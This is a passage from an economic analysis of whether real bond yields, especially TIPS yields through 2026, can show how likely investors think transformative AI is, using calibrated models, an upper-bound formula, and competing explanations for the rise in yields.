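Chow and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on measurement. Researchers who study old bonds usually have to guess what inflation people expected, often by projecting recent inflation forward. In September 2023, this method would have put expected American inflation for the next year at 3.7 percent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. A bond yielding 5 percent would have had a real rate of 1.3 percent by the first measure and 2.3 percent by the second. That one-point error is about twice the effect that an extra point of expected growth has on real rates in the survey data.

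Old government bonds also carried a risk of default. Schmelzing's estimates of real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared losing their money. Long historical studies also have to use actual growth, because there are no surveys of forecasters from years like 1890. Actual growth is an imprecise guide to what people expected, so any true connection between expected growth and real rates looks weaker.

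The relationship between real interest rates and growth can change sign with the time horizon. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, higher real rates reduce growth for a year or two. Over decades, higher expected growth should raise real rates. A study that mixes the two horizons could find almost no correlation even if both effects were strong.

These are good reasons to distrust a finding of no connection, but they do not show that a strong connection existed. The long studies measure real rates badly, and the modern data, which measure them better, cover only a few decades and include far fewer changes in growth. The weakest modern results come from comparing the levels of expected growth and real rates for ordinary bonds, the largest sample. In that comparison, expected growth explains about 1 percent of the variation in real rates.

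The internet boom may be a useful intermediate case. Klein (2026) argues in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that if new technology produces a lasting rise in productivity growth, the experience of the 1990s suggests that real rates are currently too low.

### From half a point of growth to 28 points

None of these data include anything close to growth of 30 percent a year. In the survey study, Chow and colleagues excluded periods of extreme volatility by leaving out cases in which a country's expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys. Most results remain significant when they include those cases. Moving from 2 to 30 percent growth is a change of 28 points, which is 56 times that cutoff.

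If the relationship stayed the same over that range, the real rate would rise by about 15 points on their average estimate and about 5 on their lowest. Even 5 points would be hard to miss, since the highest real rate in the forum post's data was below 5 percent. But the relationship may change. Once people are many times richer, further consumption might matter so little to them that rates would rise more steeply. Rates could instead rise much less if new products kept extra money valuable, or if people cared mainly about being richer than their neighbours.

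Chow and colleagues suggest studying places where growth varied more, such as Britain in the industrial revolution, China and the fast-growing economies of East Asia. The main obstacle is finding reliable data on real interest rates for those periods. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year in its fastest decades, so even that evidence would cover growth only a third as fast as explosive growth.

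## How much would a ten percent chance add to real interest rates?

If everyone were certain that growth was about to reach 30 percent a year, real interest rates would be far above anything on record. Forecasts of transformative AI before 2036 usually give it a much lower probability. A one-in-ten chance would add at most about one percentage point to the yield on a ten-year inflation-linked bond, and probably less. Economists do not know to within a point what that yield would be if nobody expected transformative AI.

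### The calibration

Chow and colleagues' 2023 forum post includes a small model that converts AI forecasts into interest rates. In the model, growth is 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent and stays there. The 15 percent was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed. As in their simpler examples, impatience is 1 percent a year and σ, which measures how strongly people want to smooth consumption, is 1.

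For the timing, Chow and colleagues smoothed a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. The smoothed forecast gives transformative AI a 2 percent chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3 percent a year through 2036 and 4 percent a year through 2052, for a cumulative chance of roughly 45 percent by 2043. With no chance of transformative AI, the model produces a real rate of 2.8 percent at every maturity. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate is 5.9 percent. They then scaled these probabilities up and down, and added two cases with much earlier dates.

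| Scenario | Chance before 2036 (%) | Chance within 30 years (%) | Rise in the 30-year real rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 11 | 30 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 28 | 63 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 59 | 88 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 84 | 98 | 13.0 |

The two middle columns follow from each scenario's yearly probabilities, counted from the start of 2023. The scenario with a 20 percent chance by 2043 comes closest to a ten percent chance before 2036, and it raises the 30-year rate by 1.1 percentage points. Only about a third of that increase comes from the years before 2036. The rest comes from the chance that transformative AI arrives later but before the bond matures.

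The same is true of the larger results. The 6.5-point rise is often quoted as the effect of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, but the model applies the same yearly probability after 2032, so investors in that scenario see an almost 90 percent chance of transformative AI before a 30-year bond matures. A low 30-year rate is therefore evidence against the whole path of probabilities, and someone could reject the later part of that path while still accepting a 50 percent chance within ten years.

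Interest rates depend little on whether investors expect transformative AI to bring riches or extinction. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that its arrival causes extinction from zero to 100 percent, the 30-year rate under Cotra's probabilities rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. After 20 years of 30 percent growth, people consume 190 times as much as before. With σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth about as much to them as half a cent was before, so a bond that pays out then is worth almost as little to investors as one they won't live to collect.

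A chance of bad times matters more. Chow and colleagues added a 20 percent chance that the economy stops growing at some point before 2053, which they considered unrealistically high. This reduced the rise in the 30-year rate from about 3 percentage points to 2.1, because bonds are most valuable to people who end up poorer than they expected.

### The most a given probability can add

A simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the increase in rates that does not depend on σ or on how fast the economy grows after AI arrives. The stochastic discount factor is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a particular future, and it is lower in futures where people are richer. Andrews and Farboodi point out that it could be zero if everyone is dead or already has all they could want. It cannot be negative, so at worst transformative AI would make a bond's payment worthless to the holder.

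If nobody expected transformative AI, a bond that pays $1,000 after ten years, adjusted for inflation, might yield 2 percent, which would make its price $819. If investors come to believe there is a 10 percent chance that the payment will be worthless to them, and nothing else changes, they will pay 10 percent less, or $737. Someone who buys at that price and is paid earns about 3.05 percent a year, 1.05 percentage points more than before.

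In general, if *p* is the probability that transformative AI arrives before the bond matures in *T* years, the price is multiplied by 1 − *p*. With continuous compounding, the yield is minus the logarithm of the price divided by *T*, so it rises by

Δ*y* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

A 5 percent chance over ten years adds 0.5 percentage points to the real interest rate, a 10 percent chance adds 1.05, a 20 percent chance adds 2.2 and a 50 percent chance adds 6.9. For a bond that matures at the start of 2036, a little over nine years from now, a 10 percent chance adds almost 1.2 points.

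This is also how lenders can price the risk that a borrower will default. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues estimated the probability that a government would fail to repay its bonds with the formula

*P* = 1 − exp[−*ST*/(1 − *R*)],

where *S* is the annual cost of insuring against default and *R* is the fraction of the money that lenders recover. They assumed that lenders would get back 60 percent. Setting *R* to zero and solving for *S* gives the limit above. Transformative AI affects a bond's price like a default in which the government pays in full but the money is of no use to anyone.

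A chance of transformative AI confined to the next decade would raise yields less on longer bonds. If investors saw a 10 percent chance before 2036 and none afterwards, a 30-year yield would rise by at most 0.35 percentage points, because buyers would spread the same 10 percent discount over three times as many years. Ten-year yields are therefore more informative about 2036, although most discussion of the argument has been about 30-year yields.

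The limit applies only to the effect of AI's arrival on the value of the bond's payment. Expectations of AI could raise rates by more if they also affected the economy before AI arrived, for instance through heavy borrowing to build data centres or the competition for wealth in Maresca's 2025 model. In other models, AI lowers rates. A larger effect would make a modest probability easier to detect, but nobody has measured how strong these other effects are.

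### Ten percent, followed by rapid growth

The increase is smaller if AI makes people rich gradually than if it makes their bonds worthless at once. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, spread evenly over the period, and nobody expects extinction. They expect growth of 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives and 30 percent a year after that.

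If AI arrived immediately, ten years of rapid growth would leave people about 11.5 times richer than they would otherwise have been. With σ at 1, a dollar from the bond would be worth 9 cents to them, compared with 100 cents in an ordinary economy. If AI arrived after five years, the dollar would be worth 29 cents, and if it arrived on the last day, it would still be worth 100 cents. The average over all arrival dates is

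*V* = (1/10) ∫₀¹⁰ (1.018/1.30)^(σ*s*) d*s*,

where *s* is the number of years of rapid growth before the bond matures. This comes to 37 cents for σ = 1 and 20 cents for σ = 2. The bond's price is multiplied by 1 − *p* + *pV*. With a 10 percent chance and σ at 1, that is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.37, or 0.937, and the yield rises by −ln(0.937)/10, which is 0.65 points. With σ at 2, the price is multiplied by 0.920 and the yield rises by 0.83 points.

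| Chance within ten years (%) | Upper limit (points) | σ = 2 (points) | σ = 1 (points) | σ = 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The last column is closest to the average effect in Chow and colleagues' survey data. But those data include no growth rates near 30 percent, so they are a weak reason to prefer that column.

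Applying the Ramsey rule directly to average growth overstates the effect on interest rates, because it treats that average as certain. A 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth, arriving on average halfway through the decade, adds about 1.4 points to expected annual growth. With σ at 1, the rule would then add 1.4 points to the interest rate, which is above the upper limit. But lenders care about how much the repayment will be worth to them, and once people are ten times richer, it has already lost nine tenths of that value. Growth beyond that point raises the average but has little further effect on the bond's value.

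Late arrival weakens the signal further. If the whole 10 percent chance falls in the last three years of the decade and σ is 1, a ten-year yield rises by only 0.3 points, because people have little time to become rich before the bond pays out. A 20-year yield rises by about 0.5 points. Bond prices reflect events further in the future than productivity statistics do. But unless investors expect AI to kill them, the late, sudden change that would be hardest to detect in the national accounts is also fairly hard to detect in ten-year yields.

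### How well anyone knows the rate without AI

Working backwards from a yield to a probability requires an estimate of what the yield would have been if nobody expected transformative AI. At the upper limit, the formula is

*p* = 1 − exp(−*T*Δ*y*),

so an error of one point in that estimate changes the inferred ten-year probability by about ten percentage points. In the milder case with σ at 1, it changes it by about 15. To tell a 5 percent chance from a 10 percent chance, an economist would have to know the ordinary real rate to within half a point at the very least.

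The model puts the 30-year real rate without AI at 2.8 percent, but the actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. This error of 1.2 points is slightly larger than the 1.1 points that a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add. Taken literally, the two rates would imply that investors put a negative probability on transformative AI. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on the difference between two runs of the model. But economists can observe only the market yield, which may or may not include some expectation of AI, and the yield they compare it with has to come from a model.

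Other methods of estimating the ordinary rate do not agree much better. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* collects several estimates of the natural rate, or r\*. For the last quarter of 2025, they ranged from a little under 1 percent to a little over 3 percent. The gap of more than two points is about the most that a 20 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years could add.

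Part of the disagreement is over the term premium, the extra yield that investors require for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Before using a long-term yield to forecast short-term rates, forecasters have to subtract this premium and any extra yield that investors want because inflation-linked bonds are harder to sell. Christensen and Rudebusch compare four models that use TIPS prices to estimate the natural rate. All four remove the term premium, but only two also adjust for how hard the bonds are to sell. Their estimates have differed by about a percentage point since 2020, partly because the models treat these premiums differently. Chow and colleagues judge such distortions in inflation-linked yields to be "plausibly not too large". That is true compared with a six-point rise in rates, but a one-point distortion would be as large as the whole effect of a 10 percent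 chance.

The ordinary rate also moves for reasons unrelated to AI. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes a fall of about five points in the natural rate of advanced economies over half a century, or about a point a decade, to changes in the supply of and demand for capital. Government borrowing can move rates by a point in less time. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate by Thomas Laubach that long-term real rates rise by about a quarter of a point when the projected budget deficit grows by one percent of GDP. On that estimate, an increase of four percent of GDP in the projected deficit would raise yields by about a point, roughly the same effect as a 10 percent chance of imminent extinction.

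Yields can also move this far within months. The American 30-year real rate rose from −0.4 to 1.6 percent during 2022, and the ten-year rate rose from below −1 percent in March to 1.6 percent by the end of the year. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were far more plausible causes than AI, and they were probably right, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. Attributing the whole rise in the ten-year rate to AI would have implied that investors now saw at least a 23 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years. If a rise of two points or more can have nothing to do with AI, the absence of a one-point rise is weak evidence that investors are ignoring it.

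Comparing bonds of different maturities cancels out an error in the ordinary rate, because the error affects them all, but it reveals the effect of transformative AI only if the chance is concentrated in one decade. At the upper limit, a 10 percent chance before 2036 and none afterwards would add about one percentage point to the annual return that investors require up to 2036 and nothing to the return for later years. But few forecasters believe that the chance disappears in 2036. If it continues at about one percent a year, yields at every maturity are about a point higher, just as they would be if the natural rate were higher.

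### Which probabilities yields can exclude

One way to judge a probability is to estimate what the real rate would have been without it. The ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. The table shows that rate minus the effect of each probability. The lower figure uses the upper limit of the effect, and the higher figure uses the milder case with σ at 1.

| Chance investors see within ten years (%) | Implied ten-year real rate without AI (%) |
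|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 20 | −0.6 to 0.3 |
| 30 | −2.0 to −0.5 |
| 50 | −5.3 to −2.2 |

It is very hard to believe that bond investors in 2022 saw even odds of transformative AI within ten years. If they did, the ten-year rate without AI would have had to be at least a couple of points below zero, at a time when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation. The case is less clear if σ is low, because with σ at 0.5 even odds would add only 2.4 points to a ten-year yield. But the 30-year rate would still be about 5 points higher if the yearly chance continues after the first decade, as in Chow and colleagues' scenario. Chow and colleagues were right that bond investors were not expecting transformative AI within ten years, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not.

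The first three rows, by contrast, each imply an ordinary real rate that an economist could have defended at the time, and the gaps between them are smaller than those between published estimates. Twenty percent is also hard to exclude, because it implies a rate around zero and the actual ten-year rate had been below −1 percent nine months earlier. Thirty percent is doubtful but not impossible. Yields could therefore have ruled out a chance of about one half, and perhaps one third, but they could not show whether investors put the chance at zero, 5 or 10 percent. Real yields have risen since then, which leaves room for somewhat higher probabilities, depending on how much of the rise has other causes.

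Chow and colleagues expected that 30 percent growth would "drown out the impact of any other factors" on real rates. That holds if investors are nearly certain of such growth. If they see a 10 percent chance of it, the effect is about as large as those of the other factors, such as ageing populations, public debt and monetary policy.

Halperin described the method more modestly in a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, calling it "a simple gut check" for growth of 30 percent, or of 10 percent or more. He said that markets did not seem to be predicting a transformation "with any strong degree of confidence", which is compatible with a one-in-ten chance. He thought that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, real rates would rise by about three points if investors confidently expected 5 percent growth instead of 2 percent. A 10 percent chance of transformative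 AI would add at most a third as much, so if he is right, it would be even harder to detect.

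## What explains the rise in real yields in 2026?

Between the last quarter of 2025 and early December 2026, the ten-year TIPS yield rose by about 1.1 percentage points. A ten percent chance of transformative AI within ten years could add at most roughly that much. Investors and economists have variously attributed the rise to borrowing by AI companies, government deficits, expected interest rate increases by the Federal Reserve, stronger growth, and hopes that AI will raise productivity. None of these explanations requires anyone to expect transformative AI.

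### The path since 2021

| Period | 10-year TIPS yield (%) | 30-year TIPS yield (%) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | −1.07 | −0.31 |
| March 2022 | −0.72 | −0.08 |
| December 2022 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| October 2023 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| December 2024 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1.83 | 2.49 |
| May 2026 | 2.04 | 2.73 |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.40 | 2.96 |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91 | 3.28 |

These are the Treasury's figures. The 30-year averages come from the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and most of the ten-year averages come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of its *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. The single-day figures in the last two rows come from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The ten-year yield reached 2.95 percent on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield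 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

The rise in 2026 was much smaller than the one in 2022 and 2023, when the ten-year yield rose by more than three points in nineteen months. The yield then drifted down for two years. Yields were also higher in 2000, when TIPS with more than ten years left to run averaged 3.96 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed* (2026), compared with about 3.3 percent in December 2026. TIPS were new and thinly traded in 2000, which probably raised their yields somewhat, but the internet boom shows that real rates of 3 or 4 percent can occur without anyone expecting explosive growth.

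### Real yields and expected inflation

The breakeven rate, the gap between the yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS, is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. In the last quarter of 2025, the ordinary ten-year yield was 4.10 percent in the St. Louis Fed's *Interest Rates and Price Indexes; 10-Year Treasury Yield, Level* (2026), and the breakeven rate was 2.27 percent in its *10-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate* (2026). The difference is the real yield of 1.83 percent in the table. By 2 December the ordinary yield had risen by 0.97 points, to 5.07 percent, while the breakeven rate had fallen to 2.16 percent. The real yield therefore rose by 1.08 points, slightly more than the ordinary yield did.

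The result is similar over shorter periods. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year nominal yields between late February and late September came from real yields. Five-year nominal yields rose 0.72 percentage points in the month to 25 September, and Phillips attributed 0.66 points of that rise to real yields.

Real yields rose during an oil shock. Consumer prices were 4.1 percent higher in October than a year earlier, so investors must have expected inflation to come down again. They may have expected the Fed to bring it down, which would require higher real rates for a while.

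Phillips linked the rise to growth using this same split between real yields and inflation. Real yields rise when investors expect a stronger economy, expect a stricter central bank, or want more compensation for holding government debt, but analysts who use the split treat any increase as a sign of a stronger economy. The split makes it unlikely that expected inflation was the main cause, but it can't distinguish between the other explanations.

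### Borrowers and the central bank

AI companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, Robertson reported, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Buyers of these bonds have less money left for Treasuries, so the Treasury has to offer higher yields. At that pace the companies would borrow about $350 billion over the year, less than a fifth of the federal deficit of $1.9 trillion. But the companies' demand for capital is larger than their bond sales, because they also pay for data centres out of profits they might otherwise have saved or returned to shareholders.

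A broader measure is the amount by which companies' investment exceeds their saving. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that this gap is far smaller for American companies now than it was during the internet bubble, whereas government borrowing is large by historical standards. He thinks investors want a higher yield because they fear that public debt is growing out of control.

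The fiscal explanation is weak on timing. A deficit of about 6 percent of GDP can explain why yields are high, but they would have risen in 2026 only if the deficit, or how investors felt about it, had changed. By Laubach's estimate, the projected deficit would have had to grow by more than 4 percent of GDP to account for the whole rise in the ten-year yield. That would require 2025 projections of a deficit below 2 percent, and nobody was making them. Investors may have become more worried about debts they had long known about, but that is hard to measure separately from the rise in yields it is supposed to explain.

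Expected Fed rate increases fit the timing better, and they also fit the pattern across maturities. The five-year real yield was 1.47 percent at the end of 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 5-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). It then rose by about 1.25 points, while the ten-year yield rose by 1.1 points and the 30-year by 0.8. A central bank mostly affects rates over the next few years, so its policy should move short-term bond yields most. If investors came to expect real short-term rates to be two points higher for three years, that would add 1.2 points to a five-year yield, 0.6 to a ten-year yield and 0.2 to a 30-year yield.

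This assumption is generous, since the two-year Treasury yield in December was only about one point above the Fed's rate. Even so, it explains little of the rise in the 30-year real yield. The ten-year and 30-year yields together imply that the real rate for the two decades after 2036 has risen by about 0.6 points. The Fed's response to an oil shock in 2026 is unlikely to explain that rise, but worries about public debt or expectations of faster growth could.

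### Growth, with and without AI

Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks that investors are getting used to a healthier economy. American incomes and spending were growing by about 7 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, which makes a 5 percent yield look modest. He thinks rates were unusually low in the 2010s because demand was weak after the financial crisis. In his view, government spending during the pandemic ended that weakness, and rearmament, new energy infrastructure and data centres have since added to the demand for capital. Klein treats AI as the latest of several causes, and he noted on 1 September that a productivity acceleration like that of 1997 to 2004 was not yet visible.

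Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank gives AI a larger role. He told Reuters that the bond market might be "sniffing out" a better productivity cycle (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). He offered this as an interpretation that was getting too little attention, but he had no test of it. By then, chip makers' shares had fallen by more than 20 percent while Treasury yields were surging. That counts against the idea that optimism about AI was driving yields up, although chip makers' profits are not the same as productivity across the whole economy.

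If Manoukian is right, the gains investors expect are still comparable to those of the internet boom, when American productivity growth rose by roughly one and a half points. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, an increase in expected growth of about one point a year for ten years would explain the whole rise in the ten-year yield. With the weaker relationship in Chow and colleagues' survey data, it would take about two points.

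### The autumn fall in AI shares

If the AI boom was raising yields, bad news for AI should have lowered them. Treasury yields reached a 24-year high in early October and then fell steeply as AI shares sold off, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI* (2026). At first sight, this is good evidence that the boom had been raising yields.

However, MarketWatch attributes the fall to panic buying. Investors who sell shares in a hurry often move the money into Treasuries for safety, so yields tend to drop in a stock market rout whatever had raised them. The yields on safe company bonds would be a better test. If AI companies were about to borrow less, those yields should fall too, whereas in a panic the gap between company and government yields usually widens. Robert Tipp of the asset manager PGIM instead attributed the fall to investors becoming too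 confident that the Fed would raise rates only a little.

AI shares fell again in the first week of November, after the midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter regulation and fewer permits for data centres. Brooks called this a "natural experiment", meaning an event that changes one suspected cause and leaves the others unchanged. Two-year and ten-year Treasury yields fell that week, but the yield that investors could lock in for a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not. The two-year yield rose by 0.05 percentage points after the jobs report of 6 November showed 165,000 new jobs, when forecasters had expected 70,000. Brooks would have expected a weaker response than usual if investors thought that growth depended on AI and that AI was in trouble. He concluded that long yields were high because of fiscal stress.

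Inflation-linked bonds support the negative half of his conclusion. The seven-year real yield rose from 2.42 percent on 30 October to 2.46 percent on 5 November, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 7-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). An expected cut in data centre building should have lowered it. The drop in ordinary yields that week therefore probably reflected lower expected inflation.

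The positive half is much weaker. Brooks's main evidence is a rate for the years 2036 to 2046, but a building boom in the late 2020s would mostly affect rates before then. A steady rate for the later period therefore doesn't show that the boom had no effect on ten-year yields. The election may also have changed investors' expectations about taxes and spending, so more than one cause may have changed at once. Even if AI is not the reason for high long-term yields, public debt is only one of the other possible causes, and a single week is a short time in which to separate them.

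The next week showed more clearly how inflation news and expectations of Fed policy move yields from day to day. On 12 November technology shares were falling again after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, but the ten-year yield rose by 0.11 percentage points to 5.10 percent. The latest inflation figure was high, and traders put the chance of two Fed rate increases by the end of January at nearly 70 percent, up from 11 percent a week earlier.

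### Building data centres and expecting to be rich

Companies push real rates up when they borrow to build data centres, and so do households when they save less because they expect to be rich. Of these two effects, Chow and colleagues' argument relies only on the second.

Imagine an economy that produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 80 and companies invest 20. If companies want to invest 23, real rates rise until people are willing to consume only 77, unless foreigners lend the difference. If instead people expect to be rich and try to consume 83, rates rise until they settle for less or companies cut investment. Saving and investment therefore rise when companies want to build more, but tend to fall when people only expect to be richer.

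The Ramsey rule holds in both cases because it ties the real rate to how fast consumption grows. If people cut consumption by 3 percent to make room for data centres and return to their old path over three years, consumption grows about one percentage point a year faster than usual during those years. With σ at 1, the real rate is also about one point higher, though people end up no richer than they would have been without the boom. For rates to stay that high for 30 years, people would have to end up about a third richer than on their old path.

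The two cases also depend on different people's beliefs. A data centre is a good investment if customers will pay enough for computing over the life of the equipment, and AI can be profitable without being transformative. Some executives may well be building because they expect transformative AI. Their borrowing would then raise yields even if every investor who bought the bonds disagreed with them. In that case the rise would reflect the opinions of a few heavily committed companies rather than the judgement of the bond market as a whole.

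### What a naive reader would have concluded

A reader who ignored all of this might attribute any difference between the actual yield and a "normal" one to transformative AI. In March 2022 the ten-year real yield was −0.72 percent. Chow and colleagues' model gives 2.8 percent for a world without transformative AI, so the reader would have calculated a probability of about minus 40 percent. Because a probability can't be negative, they would presumably have treated it as zero and concluded that investors saw no chance of transformative AI.

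In December 2026 the same reader could reach almost any conclusion, depending on which yield they treated as normal. The last column gives the smallest probability of transformative AI within ten years that would explain the whole difference between the December 2026 yield and the normal one.

| Yield taken as normal | Level (%) | Difference from 2 December 2026 (points) | Implied probability (%) |
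|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues' model | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 2.09 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1.83 | 1.1 | 10 |
| December 2022 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 14 |
| March 2022 | −0.72 | 3.6 | 30 |

March 2022 is the least reasonable choice, because the Fed was only just starting to raise its rate from near zero. The last quarter of 2025 is easier to defend. It gives exactly the ten percent in dispute, but only if the Fed, the deficit and $220 billion of new bonds from AI companies had no effect on yields.

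## Could investors expect transformative AI while real rates stay low?

The calculations so far assume that people who expect transformative AI want to save less. Several economists have built models in which such people save more, or in which government bond yields fall for some other reason. Andrews and Farboodi list three of these models as possible explanations for the fall in yields around releases of new AI systems. If one of them describes the bond market well, investors could expect transformative AI without pushing real rates up.

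### Better goods and new goods

The Ramsey rule treats growth as having more of the same things. In a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution published in January 2025, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker objected that growth also brings better things and entirely new ones. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. Decker argued that if AI mainly improves what a dollar can buy, a dollar will be more useful in the future, so people will save more and real rates could fall. But Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog, predicted in a newspaper column that AI would raise real rates for a considerable period.

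Suppose the quantity of goods people consume grows at the rate *g* and their quality improves at the rate *q*. If one counts goods without adjusting for quality, the Ramsey rule becomes

*r* = ρ + σ*g* + (σ − 1)*q*.

Better goods make each dollar more useful, but they also make people better off, so a further improvement matters less to them. These effects cancel when σ is 1. If quality improved by 20 percent a year and quantities stayed the same, the real rate would be 10 points lower with σ at 0.5 and 20 points higher with σ at 2. Decker's conclusion that rates would fall therefore requires σ below 1.

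Price statistics weaken the objection further. When statisticians notice that televisions have improved, they record a fall in price, and payments on inflation-linked bonds follow the price index. The yield on those bonds then responds to quality as it does to quantity. Growth of 30 percent in official GDP would also already include the improvements that statisticians had noticed. The objection then applies only to the improvements they miss, which are probably largest for goods with no earlier version for comparison.

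New goods could keep extra money valuable to people who would otherwise have run out of things they badly wanted. Someone who expects an expensive treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2035 has a good reason to save for it. But new goods would more plausibly reduce the rise in rates than cancel it. After ten years of explosive growth, with σ at 1, an extra dollar spent on familiar goods would be worth only as much as 9 cents today. To cancel the rise, new goods would have to be extraordinary enough to bring that value back up to a dollar, even for people who could already afford most of them.

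### Saving against a bad outcome

People save more when growth is uncertain. The usual correction to the Ramsey rule for this is tiny in normal times, but it can greatly understate the effect of a small chance of disaster.

If investors see a 10 percent chance that they will be ten times richer when a bond matures, the bond's price falls. With σ at 2, an extra dollar would be worth one cent to them if they became that rich, so the possibility lowers the price by 9.9 percent. If their consumption halved instead, an extra dollar would be worth four dollars, so a 3.3 percent chance of that loss would raise the price by 9.9 percent and cancel the effect. With σ at 1, canceling it would take a 9 percent chance of the same loss. A smaller chance of loss is enough because wealth can at most make the bond's payment worthless to investors, while poverty can make it worth several times as much.

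Chow and colleagues allow for this in principle, since their model gives more weight to futures in which an extra dollar matters more. But the bad outcome they tested was a 20 percent chance that the economy stops growing, which would make nobody poorer than before. Investors may face a wide range of outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from industry forecasts and technology companies' investment that expected growth is high but very uncertain.

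A halving of average consumption would be a catastrophe for the whole economy, but an individual's consumption could halve during a boom if AI took over that person's job and other people owned the AI.

### When bondholders expect to be poorer

Suppose an economy has 90 workers, who each consume $50,000 a year, and ten owners of AI companies, who each consume $150,000. Everyone knows that if nobody borrows or lends, each worker will consume $40,000 a year in ten years' time and each owner $5.64 million. Average consumption would rise from $60,000 to $600,000, or by about 26 percent a year, while nine people in ten would consume less than they do now.

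With σ at 1 and impatience of 1 percent a year, the real rate would be 1 percent if nobody's consumption changed. Workers who expect their consumption to fall by a fifth will lend at −1.2 percent, because they want to save even at a small loss. The owners would borrow at up to 45 percent a year to spend some of their future wealth now. Bond yields depend on how much the owners can borrow.

| Most that each owner can borrow today | Ten-year real rate (% a year) |
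|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.2 |
| $45,000 | 1.1 |
| $90,000 | 4.3 |
| $150,000 | 11.5 |
| No limit (each borrows $197,000) | 27.2 |

With no limit on borrowing, the rate is the same as if everyone became ten times richer. Each person lends or borrows until their own consumption is due to grow tenfold, so the original division of the gains does not affect the rate. In this example, inequality keeps rates low only if something also prevents the future rich from borrowing or makes them unwilling to.

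Maresca's 2026 model, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted, combines inequality with barriers of this kind. AI automates most human labour, and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year. The safe rate falls to near zero, whereas the Ramsey rule with σ at 1 would add nine points to the real rate. The extra return that investors require on risky assets rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation that workers with no access to risky markets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and they can put the money only in safe bonds.

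The effect on yields in this model is negative but small at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. Treasury yields would look almost normal even when growth was about to increase more than fivefold. That growth rate is still well below 30 percent, so the result does not directly cover explosive growth.

### Wealthy investors and shared gains

Chow and colleagues anticipated and answered the objection from inequality. They pointed out that asset prices roughly reflect investors' average view, weighted by wealth. If a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its wish to spend early should dominate the interest rate, even if most people expect no gain. They also argued that AI could not make the whole economy grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting people across it.

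The reply about wealth is right if the elite can borrow freely, as the last row of the table shows. But the owners in the example do only a quarter of all spending today. Most of their wealth lies in the future, and it affects today's bond market only if someone will lend against it. A founder may struggle to borrow against shares in a private AI company, since the shares could prove worthless. Lenders are willing to finance the boom, as AI companies' heavy borrowing in 2026 shows, but the companies are spending the money on data centres. Shareholders who expected to be vastly richer would also be borrowing to pay for houses and holidays.

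The elite may not want to borrow much either. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline* explains the long fall in American real rates with a model in which a shrinking class of stockholders owns a growing share of the capital. Stockholders take on more debt relative to their income and bear more of the economy's risk. Their consumption therefore becomes more volatile, which gives even rich people a reason to keep some savings in safe bonds. The model fits American data closely, which makes mechanisms like Maresca's more credible, but the data come from a period of ordinary growth.

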